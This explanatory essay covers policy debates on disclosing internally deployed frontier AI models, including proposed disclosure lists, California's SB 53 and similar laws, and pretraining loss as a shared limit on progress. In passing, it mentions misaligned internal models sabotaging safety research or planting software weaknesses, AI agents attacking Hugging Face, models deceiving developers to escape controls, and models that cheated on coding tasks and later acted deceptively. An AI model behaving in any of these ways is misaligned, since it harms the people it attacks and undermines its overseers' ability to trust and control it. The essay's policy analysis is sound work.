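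People outside the process could ask for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal agencies' records, subject to nine exemptions. The government could probably withhold the hacking tests under the exemption for properly classified information. Another exemption protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtains from outsiders. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that "confidential" covers information that a company keeps private and gives to the government under a promise of secrecy. A developer's model weights and test results would fit that description well.

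That exemption would not cover the framework itself as easily, because officials wrote it. The government might claim a third exemption, which protects internal deliberations, but courts have long distinguished drafts from the final rules an agency applies. Officials could reply that a voluntary framework is not a rule. They might also avoid the argument, because the Act does not cover White House staff whose only job is to advise the president. It does cover the Department of Commerce, so a requester's chances could depend on which office holds a copy.

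## Models used inside the company before release or without it

The White House's voluntary scheme may give officials access to a model up to 30 days before its release. By then, the company's own staff may have been using the model for months. OpenAI, for instance, kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for about ten months. People who want outside scrutiny therefore disagree about whether it should begin when a company releases a model or when somebody first uses it for work.

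Trading firms never release their models, so financial regulators can't wait for a release. Under EU rules, a firm must test a trading algorithm and a named person must approve it before the algorithm places its first order. An AI developer that reserves its best model for staff resembles Renaissance, which keeps its Medallion fund for insiders, but Medallion has to trade through brokers and exchanges, which record its trades.

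### What internal models do

An internal model has no public interface that outsiders could use to test it, and no customers who might notice it behaving strangely. Companies often don't announce internal models, so outsiders may not know they exist.

Companies use these models to carry out AI research, write code, generate training data, evaluate other models and maintain core company systems, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI has said that its researchers used Codex, its programming model, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex versions. Anthropic's staff widely used Claude Mythos Preview late in its development, and the company estimated their average productivity gain at fourfold.

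Work inside the company often gives a model access that no customer's copy has. A model that edits training code or writes training data can pass a fault on to its successors, whereas a public chatbot's mistake gives one user a bad answer. Charnock and colleagues also warn that a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, could skew safety research or plant weaknesses in the company's software. Thieves might steal the model, and a few insiders could use it for their own purposes without anybody outside knowing. The danger also extends outside the company, as in the July attack on Hugging Face, where most of the OpenAI agents involved ran on an unreleased model.

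Most writers use "internal deployment" only for models that nobody outside the company can use. Charnock and colleagues include any model that does this privileged work, even if the company also sells it. Their definition is more useful in practice because outsiders can test a public model extensively and still not know whether the developer's staff let it change training code without review.

### What developers could disclose

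Charnock and colleagues propose a list of disclosures in four categories: capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. They also consider how each kind of disclosure could hurt the company that makes it.

To report on capabilities, a developer might state what share of its internal computing goes to these models, averaged over a month. A rising share can indicate that AI is doing more of the research. But rivals could use the same figure to work out the company's research strategy, and related details might reveal a new training run long before release. The proposed remedy is to publish a summary instead of the raw amount. A company that used 2 million chip-hours on internal models in one quarter and 3 million in the next could report a 50% rise, which shows the trend but not the scale. It could tell regulators immediately which public models an internal one is related to, and tell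 everyone else after a short delay. Figures that would reveal too much even in summary would go only to regulators, or to outsiders who had signed a confidentiality agreement.

Capability disclosures would also include scores on a few public tests of programming and AI research. Running these tests takes a lot of computing power, so a developer would report scores after a major update or every 90 days, whichever came first. The most capable models may soon score close to the maximum, which would make the scores less informative.

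Usage covers the tasks that models perform and how closely people supervise them. A developer might say whether its models typically work alone for minutes, hours or days, or what proportion of the changes to its training code a human expert reviews. Competitors might learn about a new way to use AI in research from these disclosures. To prevent this, the developer can name broad uses in public, such as coding or generating data, and explain the details to trusted outsiders. Charnock and colleagues admit that this can't protect a company from regulators who dislike what they read. But regulators need the information because they might object to it, so that risk is a poor argument for withholding it from them.

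A developer describing its safety measures might disclose whether it has tried to make a model deceive the systems that monitor it. A detailed answer could help attackers, or a misaligned model that read it. Charnock and colleagues therefore distinguish between training methods meant to make a model behave well, which a company can usually describe safely, and the specific monitors and filters meant to catch bad behaviour. Outside experts would receive documents about the monitors through encrypted channels, and the public would get a redacted version.

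Governance includes which uses a company forbids, how many employees have access and what happens after a warning. Anthropic, for example, has disclosed that it set aside 24 hours to test Mythos Preview's alignment before letting staff use the model widely. The commercial risk of disclosing such information is mostly embarrassment. A company that has to publish its failings may stop looking for them, and one that sees weaker rules at a rival may decide its own are good enough. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies publish general summaries and leave the rest to confidential review.

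They would start with four items:

- the worrying behaviour a company monitors for, and how it plans to respond
- how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones
- the safety measures that apply to internal models
- how much of the work on its training code a human expert reviews

The remedies are sensible, but they give the public little information. A statement that staff use AI for "coding assistance" would be about as informative as the summaries of training data that companies post under California's AB 2013. Confidential reports could contain much more, but somebody would have to check them. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this, but think companies have little incentive to mislead because regulators can later use the written reports against them. That seems too optimistic, because a false report can only hurt a company if somebody can compare it with the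 facts, and the company holds nearly all the evidence about an internal model.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, places its strictest rules on companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used internally will get around human oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

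*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that because companies have most of the expertise, the state trusts them to choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, which officials can then check. For internal models, the public has to rely on those officials, because the law exempts the quarterly summaries from public records requests. Charnock and colleagues point out that the law also doesn't specify what a summary must contain. A company must also publish a report on the risks of each new frontier model when it makes the model available to others, but not if it only uses the model internally.

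SB 53 also lets companies remove trade secrets and details that could endanger security from the documents they publish. They have to describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. The requirement to explain removals is stricter than the terms OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with outside evaluators. But no independent person has to read the original before the company publishes the redacted version.

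Companies must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. As enacted, the law recognises four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft of them, that leads to death or injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
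- a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

An AI agent could therefore break into another company and steal its data without causing a reportable incident. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the threshold. The law, SB 53, was intended to collect early evidence of danger, but it did not cover this attack, one of the clearest warnings so far. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it.

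New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar rules. Developers must cover catastrophic risk from internal use in their frameworks and send the state confidential summaries every quarter. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Companies can sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show how they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must send the AI Office a report on each of their most powerful models, describing how they have used it and expect to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. They must also report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on severity. But the model report is due when the company puts the model on the market, so a model that wrote training data for a commercial product and was never for sale may need no report of its own. The company might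 still mention it in the product's training summary, as Anthropic does when it refers to unreleased models without naming them.

California may soon go further. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that legislators want to revisit SB 53 less than a year after it took effect. On 7 December they introduced several bills, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in *RTFB*. One of them, SB 27, would limit how much computing companies devote to AI research and make them wait before using a new model for that research. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has proposed the simpler rule that a company must release a model publicly before using it for its own AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, worries that this rule would give a company in a hurry to use a model an incentive to release it before it was safe.

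### Measuring progress with one number

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). No law required OpenAI to disclose this information about its unreleased work. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on pretraining loss, that no company would cross until people had become better at understanding and monitoring AI.

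Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. At each step, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the loss over N tokens is:

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a reader who has either number can calculate the other. OpenAI's test text is internal code that it keeps out of the training data, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

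GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, while the later model gave it about 47%. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

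*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, calculated that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and at a rate of 0.156 a year since then. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and less than one at the later rate.

OpenAI's chart also included an internal model. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) noted a clear gap between this model and GPT-6.2, which was already far ahead of the models of a year earlier. Outsiders thus learned that OpenAI had a model with stronger pretraining than anything it sold, and roughly how much stronger, which they would normally find out only through a leak.

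They did not learn how OpenAI had made the model. Better data, more computing and a better design can each lower the loss, and many combinations would give the same loss. A fund's returns similarly show that its strategy is working without revealing the strategy. The chart did give rivals one hint about method. Mowshowitz observed that OpenAI's pretraining had hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of the progress must have come from later stages of training.

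Nobody outside OpenAI can check the figures because only OpenAI has the test code. Mowshowitz also reports doubts about whether the figures can be compared over time. OpenAI changed its tokenizer when it introduced GPT-4o, and has acknowledged that its test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

### Kaplan's objections

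Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December. Like OpenAI's, it shows loss falling over time. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, welcomed OpenAI's disclosure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and wrote that companies rarely share this kind of data. He considers loss an excellent research tool but has three objections to basing a limit on it.

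His first point is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and now accounts for much of what a model can do. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures, which compare loss with Anthropic's internal index of overall capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
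| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If companies had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, GPT-4.5 would have broken the agreement, while o3, the more capable model by Anthropic's index, would have complied. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index.

Kaplan also objects that a company could manipulate the number by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. His third objection is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. A model can sometimes score well in this training by cheating. Anthropic's researchers reported in November 2025 that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks later behaved deceptively in other situations. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), Anthropic also points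 out that companies could develop better training methods while a limit was in force.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how serious the first objection is, using reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as among the best downloadable models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). A limit on perplexity would therefore slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov is not sure that the result applies to the leading commercial models, whose developers might put far more effort into reinforcement learning if they could not improve pretraining. Still, the result suggests that loss captures a large part of progress, though Kaplan is right that it misses a good deal.

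Comparing companies is harder because OpenAI and Anthropic each test on their own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the two losses are falling but not the losses themselves. The companies also split text into tokens differently. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. For example, if two models have the same total loss of 90 on a passage, the one that splits it into 100 tokens has a loss of 0.90 per token and the one that splits it into 120 has a loss of 0.75. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. An outside evaluator could then run the same secret test at every company, which would also make it harder for a company to choose a test that makes its results look good.

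Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including how capable a model is overall, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. According to The Rupture Brief, he also raised the idea of evaluators inside the companies, which OpenAI's two essays on limits did not mention.

### Tipping off rivals

Developers argue that reports on unreleased models help their competitors. A competitor that knows a much better model is coming can release its own sooner or move staff to the area where it has fallen behind. Pachocki conceded that OpenAI's figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but decided that shared safety measures were more urgent.

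Charnock and colleagues also worry about a race. If one company reports that it has moved much of its computing to internal research, others may feel they have to do the same. They therefore recommend that such figures go only to regulators or trusted outsiders. OpenAI's disclosure could have a similar effect. Rivals now have a target, because OpenAI told every developer that major mathematical results had begun at a loss of around 0.76 and that it expected more near 0.70.

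Secrecy can also make a race worse, because a company that can't see what its rivals are doing has no reason to believe they are holding back. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in an essay on 30 November that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost". According to The Rupture Brief, the essay named no outside verifier. A competitor deciding whether to pause too would have wanted independent confirmation.

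The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic is slight evidence that disclosure can encourage more disclosure. Anthropic published its curve twelve days after OpenAI did, and Kaplan described this as "responding in kind". But each company chose what to reveal, and one exchange isn't enough to tell whether the figures will also make either of them work faster. A legal duty to disclose would at least apply to every large developer, so the most open company would not be the only one to face the drawbacks of disclosure.

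The argument that disclosure helps rivals is strongest for capability scores and computing shares, which show how far ahead a company is. It is much weaker for most of the safety and governance items on Charnock and colleagues' list. If a company reports that people review 60% of the changes to its training code, that would hardly help a competitor build a better model, but a regulator would know to ask about the other 40%.
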